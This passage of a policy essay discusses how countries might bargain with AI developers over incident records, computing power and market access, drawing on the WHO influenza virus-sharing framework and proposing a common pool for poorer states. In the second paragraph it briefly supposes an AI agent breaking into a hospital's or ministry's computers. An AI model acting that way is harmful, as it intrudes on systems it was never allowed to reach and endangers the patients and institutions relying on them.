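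This would give Kenya some bargaining power, but not much, because a developer can hire Swahili speakers in California or go to an institute in Tanzania. Indonesia had a stronger position because the virus strains it held were hard to replace.

Evidence about incidents is harder to replace. A hospital or ministry may have the only record of what an AI agent did after breaking into its computers, and developers could learn from that record. Withholding it, as Indonesia did with bird flu samples, could leave other hospitals exposed to the same agent. It would be fairer for countries to share urgent warnings immediately and without conditions, and to negotiate terms for the detailed records that researchers want later. If those records turn out to be needed to stop an attack, countries should share them without conditions too.

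Some countries can offer things that developers need. Those with cheap electricity and sites for data centres could ask for a share of the computing power for public safety research. The Netherlands has no frontier developer comparable to the American ones, but the company whose machines print the most advanced chips is based there. Large markets such as India and Brazil can make access to their customers conditional, as LaForge and Orr propose. All these countries would occasionally have to carry out a threat to refuse, which would be expensive.

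Countries would do better by negotiating together. If one country asks for computing power in return for a data centre site, the developer can build in the country next door, but it has fewer alternatives if ten neighbours ask for the same share. The American health deals show how a richer government could break up such a group by offering each member slightly better terms separately.

Bargaining leaves out countries that have nothing a developer wants, and these are often the countries least able to protect themselves. The influenza framework partly solves this by having companies make their promises to WHO instead of to the country that supplied the virus, so a country can benefit without having found a new strain. An AI agreement could work the same way, with the access gained in return for Kenya's tests and India's market going into a common pool. The members would then need a rule for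 dividing it, and non-discrimination would be a reason to give a country like Malawi a share even if it had brought nothing to the negotiations.
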